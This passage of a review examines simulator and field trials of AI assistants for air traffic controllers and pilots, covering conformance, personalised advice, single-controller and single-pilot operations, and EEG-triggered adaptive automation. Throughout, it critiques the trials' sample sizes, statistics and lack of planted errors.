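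The most likely explanation is that controllers do not always solve a conflict in the same way. Westin analysed the unaided solutions from all these trials and found that controllers were fairly consistent in their broad strategy, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but inconsistent in details such as the direction and size of the turn. A controller might therefore reject their own earlier solution because another now looks as good. This makes rejection rates hard to interpret, since controllers might overrule even an assistant that imitated them perfectly.

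High acceptance rates can also be misleading. The researchers had told the five experienced controllers that every recommendation would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one commented that they "had no reason to distrust" it. Accepting nearly everything was therefore reasonable, but it means the trial could not show whether the controllers would have noticed an error.

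The traffic was also simpler than in a real sector. In the 2015 trials, all aircraft flew at one level, so controllers could only change headings and speeds.

Westin and colleagues suggest an assistant that imitates each controller at first, then gradually moves its advice towards better solutions as trust develops. This might help controllers accept a useful tool, but it would also change the assistant's behaviour just as they were learning its weaknesses. Westin also warns that conformance can increase trust regardless of how well a system performs.

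### Personal advice and explanations in MAHALO

MAHALO, a later European project, used machine learning instead of replays. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, of whom 32 provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and recommended a new heading when it found a conflict.

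The recommendations came from three sources:

- **A group model** learned from the controllers' solutions. Its input was a picture of each conflict, and its output was one of 16 ranges of turn.
- **A personal model** was meant to match the individual controller. There was too little data to train one for each person, so the researchers constructed the models from patterns in that controller's solutions.
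- **An optimised model** ignored what controllers had done. It learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little extra flying as possible.

The advice also came at three levels of transparency: the recommended heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe manoeuvres, or both with a written explanation that included the intended separation. Each controller worked through all nine combinations in two different conflicts. The trials did not include a comparison with controllers working without advice, so they show which advice controllers preferred but not whether having it helped them.

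Their agreement with the advice, which they rated from 0 to 100, varied between the countries and conflicts:

| Trial | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group | Optimised |

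The Italian results do not support Westin and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation makes an assistant more acceptable. In the first conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preferences than the advice meant to be personal. The personal models were therefore probably poor imitations, understandably, as each was based on only six solutions to a given conflict. This makes the Italian trial a weak test of conformance, but it shows how difficult a personal assistant would be to build.

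The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a separation of about 7 or 8 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the recommended one generally responded more favourably. Letting controllers set their preferred margin might therefore provide much of the benefit of personalisation, without the assistant learning everything else about how they work.

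This explanation came from an additional analysis, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers divided controllers into two groups by their preferred margin and compared them on seven measures, in four conflicts and at three levels of transparency. That allows 84 comparisons, and about four would reach statistical significance by chance. Eleven did, one of them in the opposite direction. The general pattern is plausible, but some individual findings are probably due to chance.

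Transparency had no significant overall effect, and controllers tended to respond less favourably when given more information. In the second Italian conflict, fuller explanations raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the other two kinds. This fits the earlier interviews, in which experienced controllers preferred a single clear solution to a heat map.

Lower acceptance doesn't necessarily mean the explanations failed, because a controller who can see the intended separation may have a good reason to change it. A trial must include both good and bad advice to show whether explanations work, but all the advice in MAHALO was meant to keep the aircraft safely apart.

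The Italian controllers also had no button for rejecting a recommendation. They could alter the turn or change the aircraft's level, but could not solve the conflict by moving the other aircraft. The Swedish version added that option. Acceptance by the Italian controllers therefore partly reflects the options the software gave them.

### One controller doing the work of two

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, have tried to relieve staff shortages by giving one controller the work of both the executive and the planner. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with seven controllers from Germany and Austria. They handled simulated traffic above north-west Germany at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity, which is the maximum number of aircraft allowed into it in a given period.

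Controllers working alone had six tools, including ones that could highlight conflicts expected within five minutes, accept conflict-free requests from neighbouring sectors, and generate a new route on request. Each controller also worked in a normal team of two without these tools. The researchers analysed 47 minutes of each run.

| Average result | Two controllers, 40% traffic | One controller, 40% traffic | Two controllers, 80% traffic | One controller, 80% traffic |
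|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation per run | 0.25 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Wrong exit levels per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Time spent transmitting by radio | 14% | 2% | 22% | 2% |

The teams had seven losses of separation in 11 runs, while the controllers working alone had none in 14. This is encouraging, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the claim of increased safety in the paper's title is premature. The 14 runs covered only about 11 hours, so even with no losses, the true rate could be as high as one every 3.7 hours, at 95% confidence.

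Both arrangements produced more errors than a real control room would, because the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers were told not to correct mistakes and sometimes made them deliberately.

Besides the differences in staffing and tools, the teams spoke to pilots by radio, while controllers working alone could send common instructions to every aircraft as text messages. Hunger and colleagues regard the messages as the main reason one controller could manage alone. Two controllers with the same messaging might have done even better. In practice, some aircraft lack the equipment, and pilots can take much longer to answer a message than they did in the trial.

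The results for workload are mixed. Controllers were asked every three minutes to rate their workload from 1 to 5, and the ratings did not differ significantly between those working alone and those in teams. Controllers working alone responded to each request faster, in 6.6 seconds on average compared with 8.3. This could mean that they were less busy, or that controllers in teams were slower because they were talking to their colleague. A separate analysis of questionnaires found that working alone was slightly more demanding.

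In light traffic, controllers working alone let more aircraft leave at the wrong level, though this difference was not significant either. The tool highlighted conflicts but not these errors, and the controllers had no planner to catch them. The difference disappeared in heavy traffic, so the trial is only weak evidence that people might neglect problems an assistant does not point out.

The environmental results need checking. The researchers calculated that controllers working alone in heavy traffic saved an average of 21 nautical miles of flying and 4,010 kg of fuel per run. That is about 190 kg per nautical mile, many times what an airliner burns.

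The gain in productivity also depends on what the assisted controller is compared with. If a pair can handle 60 aircraft an hour and one assisted controller can handle 48, each controller's output rises from 30 to 48, or by 60%. But the paper also cites an estimate that adding a second controller increases capacity by 60%. On that basis, one controller without the tools could already handle 37 or 38 aircraft, and the tools would add only 28%. Testing a single controller without the tools would have shown how much the tools contributed.

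The trial did not include a failure of the support tools. This matters more when controllers work alone, as at Überlingen, because nobody else is watching the traffic.

### A digital controller

Keeping track of the six tools created extra work for the controller. DLR responded by developing a digital controller that gives instructions directly to aircraft, as Böhm, Meier and colleagues explain in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*. It handles the flights it can and leaves the rest to the human. Like EUROCONTROL's planned ARGOS system and the CODA prototype, it takes over work instead of only giving advice.

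In simulations, a human and this digital controller, called DIRC, together managed up to 25% more traffic than the sector's set maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* says the traffic was handled "safely and efficiently". In these announcements, DLR doesn't say how many controllers took part, how often aircraft lost separation or how the trials measured workload. The 25% figure was the highest result, so the average may have been lower.

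If the result holds up, the gain would be much larger than the one from the tools, because the earlier trial went no higher than 80% of capacity. But a failure would also be more serious. By the estimate above, one controller without special tools can handle about 62.5% of a pair's capacity. If DIRC failed with traffic at 125%, that controller would suddenly have twice the traffic they could manage alone, including flights they had not been directing.

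The two controllers must also coordinate when they share a sector. Böhm and colleagues tested two displays for this with four controllers and six air traffic experts. One resembled flight strips, and the other was a separate screen with a copy of the radar picture. Participants looked at a still image of traffic, dealt with a request from the digital controller, and then tried to find what had changed in the original image.

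They found 67% of the changes with the strips and 63% with the separate screen, taking almost 14 seconds on average. They nevertheless preferred the separate screen, which required them to look back and forth less often. Results varied widely between situations:

| Situation | Changes found with strips | Changes found with separate screen |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 100% | 88% |
| Emergency | 44% | 63% |
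| More direct route | 56% | 38% |

With only ten participants, these differences may be due to chance. The study also did not measure how many changes people would have found without the interruption. Still, participants missed about a third of the changes after a brief exchange, which is a reason to test the displays with moving traffic. A digital controller that saves work overall could still distract the person working with it at a critical moment.

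The participants disagreed with some of the ways of dividing the work. They liked the clarity of giving DIRC all flights above 36,500 feet, but thought a fixed boundary would cause difficulties in an emergency. They did not expect DIRC to solve complex situations and preferred to direct those aircraft themselves. That would leave the human with the hardest traffic, possibly with little warning, an arrangement Bainbridge criticised.

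### The JARVIS conflict assistant

The European project JARVIS is developing assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. Its conflict-resolution assistant learned from real controllers' decisions, so its advice should resemble what controllers usually do, which was also the aim of MAHALO's group advice. Eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, tried it over three days at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

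The controllers worked in three conditions. In one, a conventional tool detected conflicts but gave no advice. In another, they had the same tool with recommendations from the AI. In the third, the recommendations came from a method based on expert judgement.

This is a better design than MAHALO's for testing whether the assistant is useful. Comparing the first two conditions shows what the AI's advice adds, and comparing the last two shows whether machine learning improves on a method that experts devised. If both kinds of advice worked equally well, an air traffic provider might prefer the expert method because engineers could inspect its rules more easily. When the trial was announced, SESAR considered it too early to give results.

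### Trials with no planted errors

None of the conformance trials or the MAHALO trials gave controllers a recommendation that would have caused a collision risk. The single-controller trial included pilots' mistakes and failed messages, but no wrong advice from the tools. DLR and SESAR have not described any test with wrong advice in their announcements about DIRC and JARVIS. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with an inaccurate conflict detector therefore remains the best evidence on how professional controllers respond to a faulty aid.

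Small samples are another problem. If eight controllers each received one dangerous recommendation and all of them rejected it, the true share of controllers who would accept it could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 34 controllers, that upper limit would fall to about 8%.

Controllers used these assistants for only hours or days, which was too short to learn where the assistant was weak or to become complacent, as they might after months of good advice. They were also often using an unfamiliar sector and display. These conditions could make an assistant look worse than it would in service, because controllers had not yet learned to use it, or make it look better, because they were watching it more carefully.

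In most of these trials, the assistant's developers also helped design or run the test. They know the system well, and early trials are partly meant to help them improve it. But they can also choose traffic that suits it, and they have an interest in reporting success. Project Bluebird reduces one part of this problem by adapting an assessment that NATS uses to train human controllers, as *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes. That assessment tests how well an AI agent controls traffic, not whether a human would catch its mistakes.

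Researchers could adapt the replay method to test for such mistakes. They could take a conflict that a controller had already solved and add a third aircraft, so that the same turn would create a new conflict. Some controllers would receive this familiar but unsafe solution as advice, others an unfamiliar unsafe one, and a third group would work without advice. If controllers accepted the familiar solution more often than the unfamiliar one, conformance would be making them less critical.

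## Simulator trials of AI assistants for pilots, and of smaller crews

Some cockpit assistants compare the aircraft's instrument readings with known problems and warn the pilot about a fault or a dangerous choice. Others help a crew choose a diversion airport, where they can land if they cannot reach their destination. Others track where the pilot is looking, and some are chatbots that answer spoken questions. Researchers have tried all of these in simulators or test flights, usually with no more than a few dozen pilots.

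### Warnings drawn from past accidents

LISA monitors a small aircraft's instruments, compares the situation with reports of past accidents and near misses, and warns the pilot without being asked. In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots to fly a simulator with either LISA or a chatbot. The chatbot was Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. It could look things up in aircraft manuals and airport documents, and pilots could type or speak their questions.

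Both flights began at Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a fully loaded single-engine aircraft. It was so hot that the air was as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet. On the first flight, the engine turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, so the only safe response was not to take off. On the second, the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway that faced a closed canyon. The flaps also had to stay up, although most training aircraft take off better with them slightly lowered. Pilots had two attempts at the second flight.

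| Safe outcome | With LISA | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First flight: did not take off | 80% | 0 of 11 |
| Second flight: climbed clear of the mountains | 100% | 4 of 11 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but no group flew without an assistant. The chatbot group came close on the second flight, when nine of its 11 pilots did not use the chatbot. The other two received a wrong answer about the flaps and crashed. Arnold and colleagues call this the first evidence that a language model's invented answers can contribute to fatal accidents in a simulator.

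The chatbot's wrong answer was dangerous because it confirmed what most pilots already believed. Both pilots who consulted the chatbot crashed, but so did five of the nine who did not. If its advice had made no difference, there would still have been a 38% chance that both of its users would be among the seven who crashed.

Anthropic has since released several much stronger generations of models, and a 2026 model might well find the right flap setting in the manual. But a chatbot designed only to answer questions would still not have helped with the weak engine, however accurate its answers, because a pilot who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to ask about it.

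The trial also suited LISA, which reasons from past accidents, because both flights recreated past accidents. The researchers did not measure how often LISA would give needless warnings on ordinary flights, or whether pilots would notice when it was wrong.

### A finished recommendation or continuous support

When an assistant recommends a diversion airport, the crew must work backwards from the answer to check it. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether it would be better to help pilots with their own reasoning from the start. They divided 32 airline pilots into four groups of eight. All the pilots had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, the runways and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The groups used different versions:

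- **Table only.** The table appeared once there was an emergency, with no AI.
- **Recommendations.** In an emergency, the system ranked the airports and recommended up to three.
- **Continuous support.** The table was available throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red. The system never recommended an airport.
- **Both.** Pilots had the highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

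The researchers' "AI" was a hand-tuned formula that scored each airport on many criteria. It used no machine learning or language model, so progress in those fields since 2024 has not made the comparison outdated.

Each pilot dealt with an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport. For the Hamburg flight, the researchers deliberately had the system recommend Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for the many other flights that would divert there too. They counted a pilot as relying too much on the system if the pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

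| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with table only |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations therefore made experienced pilots more likely to overlook something they would otherwise have considered. Only two of the eight pilots in that group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to work out their own options. Few other trials have used professional pilots and a planted flaw, and the result agrees with older experiments on automation bias.

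The evidence that continuous support is safer is much weaker. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) write in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that it led to less overreliance than recommendations did. But the difference was six pilots against four, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 60% of the time if the two versions were equally risky. The highlights also misled some pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and several pilots found this hard to ignore even though they knew the runways were safe.

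Continuous support seems to have helped most when pilots had time to prepare. When the heart attack happened, over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, many pilots with both kinds of support had already picked Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with only recommendations, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. After the Hamburg closure, when nobody was in a hurry, the version of the assistant made no clear difference to how quickly pilots decided.

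The heart attack scenario also showed that pilots can be poor at predicting their own decisions. Before the trial, four other pilots discussed the case and said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, because they preferred to stay in Europe. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. Seven of the eight pilots without AI also chose it, so the AI's recommendation does not explain the choice.

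In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having all the information in one place. That requires no AI, and even the "table only" group had it, so the trial probably understates how much any of these versions would improve on today's scattered sources. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. More pilots asked what the system had taken into account than how it worked. They asked, for example, whether its fuel figure included the reserve an aircraft must still have on landing. A clear list of what the system leaves out might have helped with Hanover, though the researchers had already told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

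Zhang and Reicherts also report that in their other experiments, which did not involve pilots, people relied too much on recommendations when decisions were hard, and increasingly so with repeated use. A pilot might likewise stop paying attention to continuous highlights after several hundred uneventful flights, which a 90-minute trial could not reveal.

### Prototypes from DLR and MIT

AIR-DA, the cockpit assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed in the European project JARVIS, supports pilots from taxiing to landing. On the ground, it follows the pilot's radio conversation with controllers and helps the pilot carry out their instructions. During the cruise, it helps the pilot make decisions about the rest of the flight, and later it helps prepare for the landing.

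DLR (2025) tested the assistant AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. The pilots flew three situations, once with the assistant and once without it, while researchers recorded their eye movements, decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust. Comparing the same pilots under both conditions allows for differences in skill, but pilots know what is coming the second time they fly a situation, so the comparison is fair only if about half of them used the assistant first. DLR had not yet analysed the data when it announced the trial that November.

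DLR also built IPAS, a demonstrator that helps crews choose another route or airport when time is short. In its June 2026 announcement, DLR said its researchers had studied what information pilots need to judge an AI system's recommendations. They concluded that trust depends on the system's performance, and also on training, gradual introduction and openness about its limits. The announcement includes no figures on whether pilots using IPAS made better decisions or noticed its mistakes.

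*MIT’s “Air-Guardian”* (Gordon, 2023) describes an earlier system that compares the pilot's attention with the computer's. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, while a "saliency map" marks the parts of the camera image that most influence the neural network flying the aircraft. If the two match, the pilot steers. If the pilot seems to have missed something, the computer takes over.

Gordon reports that Air-Guardian lowered the risk of test flights and reached its target points more often, but gives no numbers. A mismatch could also mean the pilot has seen something the network missed, and people can look straight at an instrument without taking in what it shows. Other prototypes, such as AdaptiveCoPilot, try to estimate the pilot's mental state from brain signals instead.

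Feedback from Air-Guardian's tests suggested adding a bar to the display to show when the computer had control. The Asiana crew was confused about whether the autothrottle was controlling their speed. An assistant that takes control without making it obvious could cause similar confusion and lead to the kind of lapse it is meant to prevent.

### Flying with one pilot

A second pilot can notice the first pilot's mistakes, share the work and take over. The hardest test of a cockpit assistant is therefore whether it can make up for the second pilot's absence. The industry has proposed two kinds of reduced-crew operations. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations have only one pilot for the whole flight.

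NASA and the FAA compared two-pilot crews, reduced crews and single pilots in a certified Boeing 737-800 simulator, in routine flying and after equipment failures. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, who analysed one of these failures, note that accident statistics list the flight crew as a cause in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. These statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent, and the experiment was meant to help provide the missing data.

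Randall Bailey and colleagues published the overall comparison in 2017. *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation*, by Minaskan, Alban-Dromoy and colleagues, summarises their finding that pilots could handle the abnormal situations safely, but flew less well and had an unacceptable workload. One trained pilot can often land a damaged aircraft safely, but a pilot already working at full capacity may not cope if something else goes wrong. The experiment used a conventional cockpit built for two people, so it measured how much help a lone pilot would need but did not test an AI assistant that might provide it.

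Minaskan and colleagues tried such an assistant in an Airbus A320 simulator. A researcher played the AI, talking to the pilot and showing messages and highlights in the pilot's augmented-reality glasses. Twenty-two pilots flew alone toward Bremen with about 50 minutes of fuel. A truck blocked the runway, so they had to abandon the landing, and then the wind shifted and part of the electrical system failed. Some pilots had no assistant. Others had one that answered only when asked, one that volunteered information, or one that also explained its reasoning.

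Pilots with the last version rated their situation awareness at 22 on average, compared with 15 for ten pilots who had flown the same scenario in normal crews of two. Their workload was 70 out of 100, against 63 for the normal crews. Neither difference was statistically significant, and most of the groups had only five pilots. Minaskan and colleagues concluded that the assistants that volunteered information led to better awareness, but their data are too weak to establish this.

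Because a person played the AI, the trial also avoided the mistakes that real software might make. The pilots effectively had a remote colleague who could talk but couldn't touch the controls. If even this had clearly failed to help, there would be little hope for a machine in the same role, but the result was inconclusive, so the question remains open.

### EASA's trials with nine crews

EASA commissioned the most thorough study of reduced crews, led by NLR with DLR as a partner. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. In the first, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. One pilot left the cockpit, supposedly to rest, and the other flew alone until something went wrong. Under the trial's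 procedure, the resting pilot could observe and hear a briefing for the first 15 minutes after the wake-up call, but could not act or take part in decisions.

In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, lost consciousness, seemed to recover, and then had a heart attack. Four of the nine pilots called their resting colleague back after the first or second report from the cabin, and five waited until the heart attack. Some worried about waking a captain for nothing. Pilots who called early could share the work sooner, but on a real flight this would also interrupt the colleague's rest.

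The other scenario began with a fault in one hydraulic system, and a second system failed when the resting pilot returned. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating for mental demand while flying alone was 7.9, compared with 3 in the medical case. Two pilots gave 10 and two gave 0, so an average can hide the pilots closest to their limit. All nine shut down the correct pumps, helped by clear checklists and an autopilot that kept working. Several said older Airbus aircraft would have been much harder to manage.

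Pilots had more difficulty with decisions that the checklists did not settle. In eight of the 18 flights, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the colleague was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later chose a different one. A change doesn't mean the first choice was unsafe, but one pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The pilot discovered the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic fault, and noticed because a warning sounded.

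The crews had no AI assistant, but several pilots suggested one that would recommend a diversion airport as a second opinion. The Hanover result is a reason for caution, because a lone pilot who accepts a bad recommendation has no colleague to question it. A simpler improvement would be to send details of a failure automatically to the software that calculates landing distance, instead of having crews enter them by hand as they did in the trial. Three of the nine left engine reverse thrust out of the calculation, deliberately or by mistake, which made the runways at every available airport except London appear too short. Reaching London would have taken about another hour, and the aircraft's instructions were to land as soon as possible.

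No crew flew these scenarios with two pilots throughout, so the trial cannot show how many of the mistakes came from flying alone. The landing calculations in particular were often joint work. Rutten and colleagues present the experiment as a search for possible hazards rather than a measurement of risk, and it is good evidence of such hazards. The Lisbon mistake, for example, shows how explaining a plan to someone else can expose an error the planner missed.

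### Sleep, boredom and incapacitation

The A350 trial left out much of what would make reduced crews risky. The "resting" pilots waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and everyone knew the solo period would end early. A pilot who expects trouble within the hour is unlikely to become bored or complacent.

A second experiment included real sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, brought crews to an A320 simulator at three in the morning. They planned to test ten crews twice, but tested only five, once each, because recruitment was difficult. The resting pilots slept in the cockpit with a light electrode patch on the face to record their sleep. For two crews, the solo period lasted the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes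 later.

The experiment tested whether sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, would slow the crews' response to the fire. The three crews whose resting pilot was woken early took about as long as the two whose resting pilot had been awake for more than half an hour, but with so few crews, the experiment could have missed a large effect. One of the pilots woken early felt unfit to help, so the other pilot dealt with the fire alone. Fatigue and boredom were higher during the solo period than before or after it, even though the trial lasted only a few hours.

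Simulator trials cannot safely make a pilot collapse, but a participant can pretend to. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a simulation in which pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. A person can see sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask whether something is wrong. According to the report, cameras, heart monitors and similar sensors are less accurate than a human observer, especially when a pilot is only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for odd control inputs would be slow to detect a problem during the cruise, when pilots may make no inputs for long periods.

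Pilot incapacitation is rare, but an airliner has to be safe against very rare events. Minaskan and colleagues cite a rate of 0.045 cases per 100,000 flying hours among US airline pilots, or about one in 2.2 million hours. Regulators generally require that catastrophic equipment failures occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If they applied the same standard to a single pilot's incapacitation, the backup could fail in no more than about one in 450 incapacitations. Garmin's Autoland has shown that software can land a small aircraft in an emergency, but an airliner would also need a system that recognised almost every incapacitation in time.

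Trials also cannot reproduce years of use without a failure, which could leave a pilot less vigilant and less practised. Researchers can test for this only by following pilots over time or by recruiting people who have already used an assistant for years.

### The arguments over smaller crews

Manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already fly the cruise automatically, and that better systems, procedures and training could let one pilot oversee it safely. They can point out that one pilot sometimes does this already, because European rules let a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, plus 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The proposed solo periods of up to 150 minutes would extend that practice, though the resting pilot might be outside the cockpit and harder to reach. Having two pilots also does not guarantee safety, as Air France 447 showed.

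Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, argue that smaller crews could also reduce operating costs while keeping flights safe, if airlines introduce them properly. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, most major manufacturers and cockpit-equipment suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft. The Aerospace Technology Institute, which funds British research, argues in *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021) that this work would produce advanced technology for the next generation of airliners, however many pilots they carry. That is a good argument for developing the technology, but airlines could use it without removing any pilots.

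Pilots' organisations see the second pilot as a safeguard that no existing system can replace. ALPA, the largest North American pilots' union, argues in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) that having two pilots is key to safety and security and also helps pilots learn. The point about learning deserves more attention, because first officers gain much of their experience beside captains. Qantas 32, with its crew of five, supports the argument about safety. In another paper, ALPA warns that incapacitation on a single-pilot flight could be catastrophic and cites polls in which the public opposed smaller crews. One of those polls was the union's own, and public opinion is weak evidence about safety.

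The two sides also disagree about what solo cruising is for. ECA argues that it is meant to extend the limits on how long pilots may work, by giving them more rest during the flight. Rutten, Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators planned to relax those limits. They therefore expected no savings for airlines, which would still have to pay for new equipment and training. If regulators did relax the limits, airlines could save money, but interrupting a pilot's rest might then leave the flight unable to reach its destination legally. Pilots in the A350 trial feared that this would discourage them from calling for help.

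In June 2025 the final report concluded that nobody could currently show that extended minimum-crew flying was as safe as flying with two pilots. The main obstacles were incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, missing cross-checks and physical needs such as going to the toilet, which a lone pilot could not do for two and a half hours. The report did not conclude that such flights would be unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work. It was still reasonable to expect those who want to remove a safeguard to show that doing so is safe.

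AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) described the result as a temporary pause and said Airbus was expected to continue its research. FLYER reported that ECA considered the idea stalled for the time being. EASA redirected its rulemaking towards advanced cockpit technology for flights that keep both pilots. It would consider smaller crews again only if a "smart cockpit", which could lighten the pilots' work and monitor their alertness, proved its safety benefit on those flights. With two pilots aboard, the second could catch the technology's errors while airlines and regulators learn how often it makes them. They would still need separate trials to find out how a lone pilot would handle the same errors.

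## Studies that measure the operator's mental state and shift work to the machine

The "smart cockpit" EASA has in mind would monitor pilots' alertness. Some researchers go further and use such measurements to set how much work the machine does. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which software takes on more or less work as the traffic or the operator's condition changes. DLR's digital controller, by contrast, takes over flights without measuring anything about its human partner. Ideally, an adaptive assistant would step in only when the operator was overloaded, so that the operator kept practising and following the traffic the rest of the time.

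### From sensor to action

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, slow theta waves over the front of the head tend to strengthen, while faster alpha waves further back tend to weaken. Other systems measure heart rate, sweat on the skin, blinks or eye movements.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built a complete system of this kind for air traffic control. Software corrected the signals from nine electrodes for blinks and discarded stretches that movement or speech had probably spoiled. Each controller first worked three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, and a classifier learned which features of that person's brain waves best separated the two. It then combined them into a score:

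y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Each f is the strength of a brain rhythm at one electrode, each w is its weight in the classifier, and b is a constant. The software averaged the score over 30 seconds. Aids came on when the average rose above that person's threshold and went off when it fell below.

Every step can introduce errors. A classifier trained on one easy and one hard recording may learn to detect something that accompanies busy traffic, such as talking or reaching for the mouse, instead of the operator's mental state. Veyrié and Kebir warn that many things besides mental state alter these signals, and that studies disagree about how some mental states affect them.

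Averaging makes the score steadier but slower to respond. If workload jumps and the threshold lies halfway between the old and new levels, a 30-second average takes 15 seconds to reach it. In that time, two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each get 4 nautical miles closer.

On the calibration recordings, the classifier was right 75% of the time on average. If it were equally accurate in service, for both calm and overloaded periods, and a controller was overloaded in 20 of every 100 half-minutes, it would detect 15 of those 20 but also trigger in 20 of the 80 calm ones. More than half of its triggers would then be false. Averaging should improve on this, but the 75% may be too high. Successive two-second samples overlapped by 94%, so the researchers may have tested the classifier on nearly the same data it had learned from.

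A false trigger in a calm period takes work from someone who has little to do, but at a busy moment it can disrupt a plan. For example, a controller may be deliberately holding back an instruction until a neighbouring sector agrees to a transfer. If the assistant takes over that task, the controller has to notice, work out what the assistant is about to do, and take the task back. Even a brief exchange with the software can make people miss changes in the traffic, as DLR's display study suggested.

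Handing work back to the operator is also risky. The machine's help may lower the measured workload below the threshold, so the help stops while traffic is still heavy.

### Brain signals that switched on aids

Aricò and colleagues tested their system with 12 students who were finishing three years of controller training in Toulouse. Each student worked two 15-minute scenarios in which the traffic went from easy to hard, one with the aids available and one without. The aids changed the radar screen but did not take over any flights. They hid aircraft that would not enter the sector, withheld less important alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made conflict alerts more conspicuous.

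The aids came on more often in hard traffic, as intended. The students completed screen actions, such as entering a new level, faster when the aids were available (p = 0.045). In hard traffic, their brain-based workload score was also lower with the aids available. Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although the paper's discussion treats the ratings as confirmation.

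The brain-based result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study used the same score to trigger the aids and to measure their success. The faster actions do not have this problem, but the time someone takes to use a menu is little evidence of whether aircraft stay apart.

The experiment also had no condition in which the aids were always on, or came on when the number of aircraft rose. A less cluttered screen might help regardless of when it appears. Brain signals can evidently operate an aid in real time, but this trial doesn't show whether they time it better than a simple traffic count would. In an earlier study by Hussein Abbass and colleagues, four controllers used a system that combined brain signals with measures of traffic complexity. They thought they performed better with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

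### CODA's forecasts and final simulation

The European project CODA, which ran from September 2023 to February 2026, tried to act before a controller became overloaded. This required forecasting the traffic, the tasks it would create, and the controller's mental state.

CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out* reports that the researchers first built a model to predict the controller's coming tasks in order, but had too little labelled data to make it accurate. They replaced it with one that estimates how likely each flight is to need each type of task in the next few minutes, then adds up the probabilities across all flights. For example, if ten flights each had a 30% chance of needing a new level, it would forecast three level changes. This is enough to foresee a busy period but not to prepare specific instructions.

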